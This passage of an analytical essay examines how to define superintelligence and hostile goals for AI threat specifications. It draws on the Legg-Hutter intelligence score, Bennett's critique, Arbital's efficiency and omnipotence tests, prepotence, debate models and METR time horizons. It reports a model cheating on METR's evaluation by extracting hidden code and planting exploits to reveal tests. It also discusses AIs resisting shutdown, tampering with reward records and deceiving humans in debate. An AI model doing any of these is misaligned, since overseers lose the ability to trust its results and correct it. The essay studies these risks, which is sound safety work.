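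Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine than acting is, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If some program generates a sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor that uses the same kind of weights is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length. If a new machine makes the program 20 bits longer, the limit rises by that multiple of 20, however long the sequence is. A bad machine can still determine the first few predictions, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, but its influence fades as the sequence grows.

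One remedy is to make the agent explore more, as the algorithm BayesExp does. Over time, BayesExp's average results approach the best still available to it, whichever machine is used. But Leike and Hutter warn that it has to try actions known to be very likely to prove extremely harmful or dangerous.

### The search for a natural machine

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose these machines. The one that makes every policy optimal even has to be rebuilt whenever the agent's lifetime increases. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural, and finding a natural machine might make the score objective. But it is hard to define "natural" without just listing the machines we dislike.

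One test is whether two machines can simulate each other with short programs. The dogmatic machine does too well on this test. It needs only about 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The ordinary machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a program little longer than the combined programs for the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$, and a policy of doing nothing needs only a very short program. The test also requires a trusted machine for comparison, so, as Leike and Hutter observe, it only replaces one choice of machine with another. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice in 2010 by comparing all machines with one another. He worked out how likely each machine is to simulate each of the others, counting shorter simulating programs as more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution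 exists.

Others have made little more progress on choosing a machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the score into a practical test and found no canonical machine. They thought the choice could affect results significantly, especially for agents of limited ability. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, still treated the question as open and added a third machine to the list of those to avoid.

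*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score to give its informal definitions some grounding, but says that this use is "not literal". It acknowledges that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a system on it. Legg and Veness had similarly thought that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world. This is sensible advice for anyone worried about what a system could do in our world, but the score then measures performance on a sample of tasks that somebody chose, and other people can dispute the sample.

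### Bennett's case against software intelligence

Michael Timothy Bennett sees a more basic problem than the choice of machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that software has no performance of its own. Bennett writes success as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the program, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it, such as hardware, and $f_3$ is the environment. The same signal from a program might make one robot open a valve and another close it. He concludes that any claim about the performance of $f_1$ alone is subjective. He calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that mind and body interact through the pineal gland. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he therefore starts his analysis from the environment rather than the agent.

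Others see no such problem. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that because computers are Turing machines, their physical form doesn't affect their computations. Genewein and colleagues likewise consider it an advantage of AI that the same system can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position, scoring an algorithm and its hardware as a pair.

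Bennett is right that what a system achieves depends on its hardware and surroundings, which is why a specification needs a setting. But claims about software can still be objective. If two chess programs run on the same computer and one wins nine games in ten, that is a fact about the programs, given that computer. Bennett also applies Leike and Hutter's result too broadly. Their reference machine determines how much weight each environment gets, and is not the hardware that carries out an agent's actions. In the table, P and Q behave the same way for both reference machines, and only the weights differ.

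Bennett's alternative describes body, environment and goal together. He starts with the possible states of the environment and treats a simple claim as the set of states in which it is true. A body or computer can express only some claims, which make up its vocabulary, and it combines them into statements. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a statement that limits how the system may complete an input. The "weakness" of a policy is the total number of completions it allows. Suppose two policies both give the right outputs on the examples so far, but one allows 4 completions and the other 40. Bennett chooses the second, since it rules out less and is more likely to stay correct when the task grows. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing by weakness raised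 the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent compared with choosing by simplicity.

At Bennett's upper bound on intelligence, a system has the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies for its task, and it uses the weakest of these. A vocabulary containing every possible claim would do best, but no finite system can have one. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

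The bound doesn't justify the word "safer", because a system could fall far short of it and still outplan every human institution, just as a real machine could be dangerous without coming close to AIXI. Bennett's theory also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But the number of tasks of each kind depends on the vocabulary, and anyone specifying a threat cares about a small and unusual set of tasks. Like Legg and Hutter's weights, equal likelihood is an assumption about which tasks count that people can reject.

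Bennett's 2025 survey offers a simpler comparison, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and more. This needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including P and Q. Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality suggests that no policy would rank above another if the tasks included every computable environment, so an author who wants to compare systems this way has to list the tasks.

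### One word for several abilities

Even with an agreed machine, the score would summarise many abilities in one number, and a system may not be able to improve them all at once. The economist Robin Hanson compared intelligence with "betterness" in a 2011 post, *The Betterness Explosion*. Cars, schools and recipes can all get better, but nobody expects to find a general theory of betterness that improves everything at once. "Intelligence" may be a similar label for many separate improvements. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses Hanson's further argument that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly.

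The comparison is a good objection to inferring from a high score that a system can raise its own score, since P's score of 0.5 does not show whether P can design AI systems. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will speed up AI research, because that claim depends on one fairly specific ability, which researchers can try to measure directly.

A related objection is that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do nearly every cognitive task that humans can do, a single quantity that can grow, and skill at prediction and planning. Rapid self-improvement is easiest to argue for if intelligence is a single quantity, since one can then suppose that it grows in proportion to itself. The claim that a superintelligent system would be good at everything from hacking to persuasion requires ability at nearly every task. Bostrom's orthogonality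 thesis, that intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, is most plausible if intelligence means skill at planning. If no single sense supports all three claims, Bostrom can't combine them into one argument, even if each is plausible separately.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that a few underlying skills might improve performance on many tasks, or that a system could improve several abilities at once even if no single quantity underlies them. Either might be true, but each would need separate evidence. Anyone specifying a worst case can avoid the problem by listing the abilities that each step of the argument requires and explicitly assuming that the system has them all.

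### What a specification can take from the score

Legg and Hutter's definition is a good template for a capability assumption, because if an author lists the environments, rewards and weights, other people can check what follows. But writing "assume the system is AIXI" isn't enough, even as a worst case, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior might do nothing. The author also has to state the prior and what the system already knows. AIXI is a learning method that starts without data, so a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training data, as Genewein and colleagues note.

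A high score doesn't show that a system could carry out any particular attack. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Suppose the shortest description of a data centre and its defences took 1,000 bits, surely a large underestimate. Breaking into it would add at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to the score. Two systems could therefore have almost the same score even if one can always break in and the other never can.

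A low score doesn't show that a system is harmless, either. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that reasons as well as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as it can, and Leike and Hutter observe that minimizing reward is just as hard as maximizing it. A system that ignores the rewards and pursues its own goal could also score badly. The threat depends on what a system could achieve if it tried, but the score measures only the reward it earns.

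## Defining capability by comparison, by limits and by measurement

An author can define a system's capability by comparing it with people, describing its effect on the world, assuming that only logic or physics limits it, or measuring it on real tasks, instead of relying on a single score. Each method supports different conclusions about the threat.

### Efficient agents

Yudkowsky compares a system with whoever is judging it. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient relative to you if its beliefs and plans never contain a real error that you could systematically predict.

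A superintelligence can't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But suppose you expect it to overestimate the number by 10 per cent. The machine can follow whatever reasoning led you to expect this, so it would already have made the correction. Heavily traded shares are similar. Their prices are sometimes badly wrong, but an uncle who claims he can reliably predict 10 per cent changes a month ahead is mistaken. One way to write this condition is

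$$\mathbb{E}[X - \hat{X} \mid I] = 0$$

where $X$ is the true quantity, $\hat{X}$ is the machine's estimate and $I$ is everything you know, including the estimate. The machine may be wrong, but you can't tell in which direction.

An agent's plans are efficient if they serve its goal at least as well as the best plan you can think of. Most people should already regard a chess program this way and conclude that a move that looks like a blunder is better than it looks. Arbital made an exception for the strongest human players, who might still find a real mistake if they had hours to think. A fully efficient agent's plans would serve its goal at least as well as any plan humanity could think of, in every domain.

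Suppose someone claims that a machine built to make paperclips would trade with us because trade would bring it a million paperclips. If you can see a way for it to get two million without trading, you have reason to doubt the claim. Either the machine won't trade, your plan has a flaw, or trade would bring it more paperclips than it seemed.

An efficient machine will do at least as well, by its own standard, as your plan to seize every steelworks, but it may not adopt that plan. Another plan might produce three million paperclips and hurt nobody. To infer harm, an author has to show that every plan at least as good as the harmful one is also harmful. The comparison also covers only the options the machine has, so an efficient machine with no way to affect anything could be harmless.

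Firms fail this test, although Hanson considers them superintelligences of a kind. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. The mistake lasted because they couldn't make money by correcting it.

One reader of the entry argued that any superintelligence must be efficient. The reader's reasoning was that a machine will correct any bias it knows about, and a superintelligence is by definition better than we are at predicting the errors left in its own estimates, so it will already have removed any error we can predict. This argument is valid if the definition includes skill at predicting one's own errors, but a system could lack that skill and still be far better than any human at physics and persuasion.

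Christiano objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting conclusions but necessary for almost none. People usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. In his view, when a system becomes smarter in every way, it gets harder for humans to do anything useful, but the kind of safety problem stays the same. He even thought that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier. A comment on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly complains that Yudkowsky often describes problems as hard because the agent is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

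Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. He defended it as something to expect from enough cognitive power, and as a short reply to people who imagine a superintelligence missing a strategy they can see. He added that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, since it can't even play superhuman chess.

Christiano's point matters most to an author who wants to say when danger begins. In Arbital's own example, a machine resists being switched off. To do this, it needs to know that it runs on a computer with an off switch and that it is less likely to achieve its goal once it is off, and it needs to be able to plan across different domains. Neither ability requires it to outdo humans at everything, so an author writing about off switches can assume these two abilities without assuming efficiency. An author who only wants to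 show that a safeguard fails against the strongest opponent can reasonably assume efficiency.

### Never losing to a human

Some games leave no room for superhuman skill. Arbital's *Superintelligent* therefore requires a machine, in each cognitive domain, either to be far better than every human or to perform as well as possible. Even a superintelligence can't outplay a careful human at noughts and crosses, though it might sabotage the opponent in a real match if winning were important to its goals.

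Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, deals with such games by asking only that the machine never lose. A general-purpose AI is superhuman if it meets three conditions:

1. It outperforms a reference human in at least one game.
2. The human does not outperform it in any game.
3. Experts in each game judge that its strategy is not below average.

The games are finite and have two players, who both see every move. The players swap roles, and one outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher however many times they repeat the contest.

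Ismail proves that no machine can meet these conditions if the human is rational, can read the machine's source code and has a mind that the machine can't copy. His proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as the game goes on, but a player who stops at the right moment gets more than the other. The player with the last turn earns more by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player should stop immediately. In experiments with long centipede games, people overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity and earn more as a result.

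Suppose the game has ten turns and the machine goes first. If it stops on its first turn more than 75 per cent of the time, its average payoff is below 4.5. Ismail counts anything under 5 as below average, so the machine fails the third condition. If it continues more often, a human who has read its code can choose the best moment to stop and come out ahead, so the machine fails the second condition.

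The theorem is a better argument against the second condition than against the possibility of superhuman machines. Outperforming means getting more than the opponent, but a machine's goal may not depend on what anyone else gets. If the machine finishes with 9 and the human with 11, the machine has lost by Ismail's definition, although it did far better than it would have by stopping at once. A machine that loses one game to someone who has read its code could still be dangerous elsewhere.

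Ismail accepts that a superhuman machine might exist if any of his assumptions failed, and he recommends making research on such systems widely accessible. But code is useful only to someone who can work out the best reply to it, and he assumes without argument that the human can do this.

### Defining a system by its effect

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system "prepotent" if it meets two conditions. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change doesn't count as stopping it. The definition doesn't refer to intelligence.

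A system could become prepotent without being good at everything. It might outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, copy itself and consume resources too fast for people to intervene, or manipulate nations into giving up control. Critch and Krueger compare the self-copying system to a virus, which can kill a large animal just by getting past its immune system, even though it isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. They also count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, so the threat could come from many programs that aren't prepotent individually.

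By definition, people can't stop what a prepotent system does, so an author who assumes such a system doesn't have to argue that point. The assumption helps in asking what would happen after a clever machine escaped control, but not in showing that it would escape. Critch and Krueger argue that an arbitrary prepotent system would most likely make the Earth unsurvivable, because humans need particular air, water, food and temperatures, while machines can operate under the ocean or on Mars.

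The condition about agreement leaves out some disasters. If people could shut a system down by acting together, but argued until it was too late, the system would not have been prepotent at the start, though it might kill just as many people. Prepotence also depends on the state of the world, since a program that copies itself may be unstoppable if most computers are badly protected but only a nuisance if they aren't. Nobody should use the obvious test for prepotence, which is to deploy the system.

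### Minds without limits

In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks what an AI's code would do if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If the result would be a catastrophe, only the AI's ignorance or weakness is preventing one. He would treat this as a bug even if the AI will never have such power. Similarly, if NASA found that an alignment of four planets would make its software blow up a rocket, its engineers would fix the software even if the next alignment was a century away.

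The test can change a design. For example, programmers might plan to watch for sudden gains in an AI's power and press a pause button if they see one. This plan works only if the gain is slow enough for them to react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI detect the gain itself and pause until somebody approves it. He still favours precautions such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

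Assuming that an AI is omnipotent is a way to test its goal and design, not a realistic assumption about its capability. Passing the test doesn't prove that a weaker version is safe. For example, an omnipotent machine whose goal is to get a cup of coffee can simply get one, but a limited machine might first need to prevent people from switching it off.

Christiano asked what the test requires when an AI has many parts, or a world has many AIs, and only one of them becomes omniscient. He thought safety in that case would be nice to have but seemed ambitious. He didn't expect large differences in power to arise unnoticed by the AI systems that design new ones. Yudkowsky replied that the design should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another and then limit that part or shut down. Another participant noted that Christiano had called the situation unlikely, not safe. The specification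 can settle this disagreement by stating whether it covers such differences in power.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, has an exact model of an unlimited mind. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has an ordinary computer and a coin. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, rather than the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly tosses the coin to pick one, shows the prover a copy with the dots shuffled, and asks which network the copy came from. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy contains no clue, so a lying prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

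A weak verifier can therefore catch a liar with unlimited computing power, whatever the liar's goals. But this works only if the prover cannot see the coin and can do nothing except send answers to a verifier who always follows the same procedure. A human verifier might not follow it if tired, frightened or bribed. The method also needs a claim as exact as one about two networks, and "this plan is safe" is not that exact.

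Game theory can model a superintelligence as a player with unlimited knowledge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models superintelligent advisers who know the answer to a question and a human who does not. Each adviser mainly wants the human to pick its answer, but also cares slightly whether the human is right. The advisers answer in turn, after hearing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. If they disagree, they present evidence for their answers over several rounds.

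Suppose there are two possible answers, the truth is slightly easier to support, and the advisers slightly prefer the human to be wrong. A single adviser lies, because the human has to accept its answer. With two advisers, the first can't gain by lying, since the second would tell the truth and win the debate, so both tell the truth. With three, all of them lie, because two liars can present enough evidence to outweigh the small advantage of the truth. Sornwanee proves that the advisers tell the truth whenever their number is even and lie whenever it is odd. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the advisers slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses.

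The advisers know the same facts in every case, so specifying that they know everything is not enough to predict whether they deceive us. The theorem also assumes that each adviser reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so. It doesn't cover advisers who can make a binding agreement to lie together.

### What no reasoner can do

A mind has to measure the world before it can predict it, and its measurements are never exact. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses three games to show the consequences. Almost everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, machines have outplayed the best humans since 1997, so humans had room to improve. But in pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times first.

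Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the limit for a ball that bounces between three round disks on a flat table without friction. Each disk has radius $R$, and the gaps between them are at least $L$ wide. Suppose we know the ball's path to within a small sideways distance $\delta_0$. Because the disk is curved, this error changes the direction in which the ball leaves by at least $2\delta_0/R$. By the time the ball has travelled a distance $L$ to the next disk, the error in its position is at least $2L\delta_0/R$. After $N$ bounces it is

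$$\delta_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N \delta_0.$$

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. If it starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres},$$

or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one at all. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from escaping this limit by starting with a more exact position, because the ball's velocity then becomes less certain.

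If the initial error is a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails by the fourth bounce. Better instruments that cut this error a millionfold would delay the failure only until the twelfth.

How much this limits a superintelligence is a separate question. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that a calculation about an idealised table with no player can't show a limit on players' skill. Heninger's own description of professionals partly supports the objection. They avoid the chaos by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable.

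*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made superintelligence impossible, it would make humans impossible too, since we also have to plan in a chaotic world. People can control some chaotic systems without predicting them far ahead, for example by using rapid vibration to hold a double pendulum upright. Chaos would protect us only if humans had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and there is little reason to assume that.

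Mathematics sets other limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, which is never reused. No amount of intelligence can recover the message without the key, because every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well.

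Some limits are only practical. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys of a common type of cipher, at a billion billion keys a second, would take about 10 trillion years. But a superintelligence might find a shortcut, since nobody has proved that none exists, or it might bribe someone who knows the key. A limit like this blocks only one route to an outcome, so an author who wants to rule out the outcome has to show that every route is blocked. Arbital makes a similar point about physical limits in general with the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone who walked into it in a flame-retardant suit.

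### Measuring how long a task a system can do

An author who wants a capability assumption based on evidence might start with the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each takes. METR then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take rather than how long the AI works, at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time.

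In a simple version of this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The system then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. If an attack required ten 16-hour tasks in a row, with independent failures and no second attempts, it would work about once in a thousand tries. Whether the system can try again therefore matters as much as its horizon.

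METR warns that the human times behind this number are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project, and that horizons in other fields can be very different. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of completing each task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

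The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect very different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could correspond to a true one of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

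The method is weakest for the most capable systems. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The following month, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

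| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Neither simple way of scoring is right for a threat specification. A system that breaks into the hidden tests has shown the kind of skill that a safeguard must withstand, so calling the attempt a failure understates the danger. But finding one weakness in a test doesn't show that the system could complete weeks of engineering, which is what 270 hours suggests.

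The full title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks raise the level of capability that METR can measure, but it had to estimate how long people would need for them.

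The same model can have very different horizons under different conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50 per cent horizon of a newer OpenAI model between 8 minutes and an hour when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Confidence in this estimate is low because the model completes nearly all the tasks in the set.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He says that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete inside the company with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of all work. But usage records may also be biased, because staff choose which tasks to give the AI.

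Adding longer tasks cannot make the time horizon a definition of superintelligence. If a system completes every task in the set, its success rate never falls to half, so the data give only a lower bound on its horizon. A task that no human could finish has no human completion time, so it cannot be used to measure a horizon. Time horizons are better evidence for assumptions about the least a system can do than about the most it can do.

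### Definitions for laws and campaigns

Legislators and campaigners need a definition that someone can apply to an actual system. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to Bostrom's and also leaves open which tasks count and whom the machine must outperform. An inspector could use it to rule out a system that fails at many ordinary tasks, but not to decide a close case.

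The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, sets a lower standard of performance but adds other conditions. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A system that lacks these characteristics also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to have them.

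An agency could test the first two conditions once it had chosen the tasks, time limits and people to compare against. The third is harder to apply, because two experts could see the same test results and disagree about what is plausible.

The bill decides which advanced systems to evaluate by a simpler criterion, whether training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A developer can calculate this number and a regulator can check it against records. But two systems trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do.

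## Stating the goal: what "hostile" can mean

Two systems with the same capabilities may pursue different goals, so a specification also has to state the system's goal. People who call a superintelligence hostile may mean that it has any of the five goals below. Here $U$ is the system's utility function, $U_H$ is a function that represents what humanity wants, and each $x_i$ is a feature of the world, such as the number of paperclips or the amount of clean air.

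| Goal | As a formula | The fear it captures |
|---|---|---|
| The exact negative of human utility | $U = -U_H$ | A demon that wants us to suffer |
| A proxy goal indifferent to people | $U = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$, though $U_H$ also depends on $x_{k+1}, \dots, x_n$ | A genie that grants a wish exactly as worded |
| A goal drawn at random | $U$ drawn from a probability distribution $D$ | An alien mind with no interest in us |
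| Reward or test scores | $U = r_1 + \dots + r_T$, where $r_t$ is the reward recorded at step $t$ | A cheat who rigs the exam |
| Malice learned as a character | No utility function, only a chance $\lambda(h)$ of acting like a villain after the history $h$ | A villain out of fiction |

Defining $U_H$ requires a large assumption about how to weigh people's incompatible wants. Once $U_H$ is defined, the negated goal is the easiest of the five to define, because it needs only a minus sign. It also makes the scenario a zero-sum game, in which the machine gains exactly what humanity loses. An author can then work out what the machine would aim for by finding the outcome that is worst for humanity.

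Suppose that human utility is 100 if people thrive, 0 if everyone dies and −100 if everyone lives on in misery. A machine that minimizes this utility would keep us alive in misery, whereas one that maximizes only the number of paperclips might kill everyone to make room for factories. If the failure condition is extinction, only the paperclip machine could meet it. Whether a proxy goal leads to harm depends on whether the machine can advance it by using up things the goal leaves out.

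The consequences of assuming a random goal depend on how the author divides up the outcomes. Suppose an author lists 1,000 possible futures, of which people survive in 10, and gives each future an independent random value. The chance that people survive in the future the machine values most is then 1 per cent. If the author groups the 990 deadly futures together as one, the chance rises to 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Somebody has to choose the distribution and defend it, as with the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's score. Dalrymple's quasi-worst-case assumption avoids the random draw by taking the most dangerous option among those that fit the training equally well.

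A system that developers train with rewards may not have reward as its goal. Training favours whatever behaviour scored well, and a system could score well because it aims to do the task or because it aims to get a high score. The difference matters when the system can change the record of its rewards. A system that aims for a high $r_t$ might take over the computer that stores the number, and then guard that computer against anyone who might correct the number.

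A learned character is the hardest of these to express as a utility function. A language model can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant or as a villain, depending on what came before, so $\lambda$ may be near zero in one conversation and high in another. Such a system could do terrible things without ranking outcomes consistently.

### Why few people expect the exact negative

Few people predict that a machine would acquire the negated goal, because it is one very specific goal among many possible ones. Even with only ten possible outcomes, there are 3,628,800 ways to rank them from best to worst, and just one is the exact reverse of ours. A machine trying to make us as badly off as possible would also need to know as much about what we value as one trying to help us. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one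 with values like ours. The same reasoning applies to the negated goal, since reversing our values doesn't make them simpler.

A programming error once produced a reversed goal on a small scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages with text that people would rate highly. The model was supposed to maximise $r - \beta d$, where $r$ is the predicted human rating, $d$ measures how far the writing strays from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for straying. A change to the code reversed some signs, so the model in effect maximised $-r - \beta d$. The penalty still kept its writing fluent, but training now favoured the text that people would like least. The human raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and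 the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

So a sign error can last long enough to produce a fluent system with a reversed goal. But this error reversed a prediction of how people rate short pieces of text, which captures very little of what humanity wants. A similar error would produce $-U_H$ only if developers had already given a machine $U_H$. The exact negative is therefore mainly a danger when developers have almost solved the alignment problem, which fits the suggestion by one of Baumann's readers that near misses would be the worst failures.

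### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

A machine clever enough to outwit humanity could still devote itself to paperclips if intelligence and goals are independent, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, though many people find this hard to believe. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and begins by conceding that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe can't function at all. Armstrong excludes such goals and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

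Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, which would pursue whatever reward signal someone connected to it. AIXI can't exist in practice, so he imagines giving a similarly impossible super-agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible.

Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is some goal $G$ that no efficient algorithm could pursue. A human society with huge resources would have to fail to build one even if it tried for a million years. It would also have to fail if it pursued $G$ itself, because a society can act as an agent too. This is very hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips. If somebody threatened to destroy a rich country unless it made as many paperclips as it could, the country would surely make a great many,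 and its engineers wouldn't become less intelligent by doing so.

For machines that people could build, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. He thinks that if even one person has ever had a goal, and we can build human-level AI, we could build one with the same goal. He claims that this makes the thesis more likely for such machines, but not that it proves it.

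This is a good argument that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence is possible, which is enough to justify including one in a worst-case scenario. It doesn't estimate how likely one is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by replacing the claim about possibility with a much stronger one. Armstrong himself expects developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he takes the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't give an AI good goals if its developers fail to.

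### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they deny that these two claims together show that AI threatens our existence, because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that outwits us would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and humans can question their goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal.

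Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary. If the machine can think about its power supply, which is outside the game, they see no reason why it couldn't go further and question the game itself.

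They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion. The general readily changes her immediate aims, but she does so to win the war, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether her side deserves to win.

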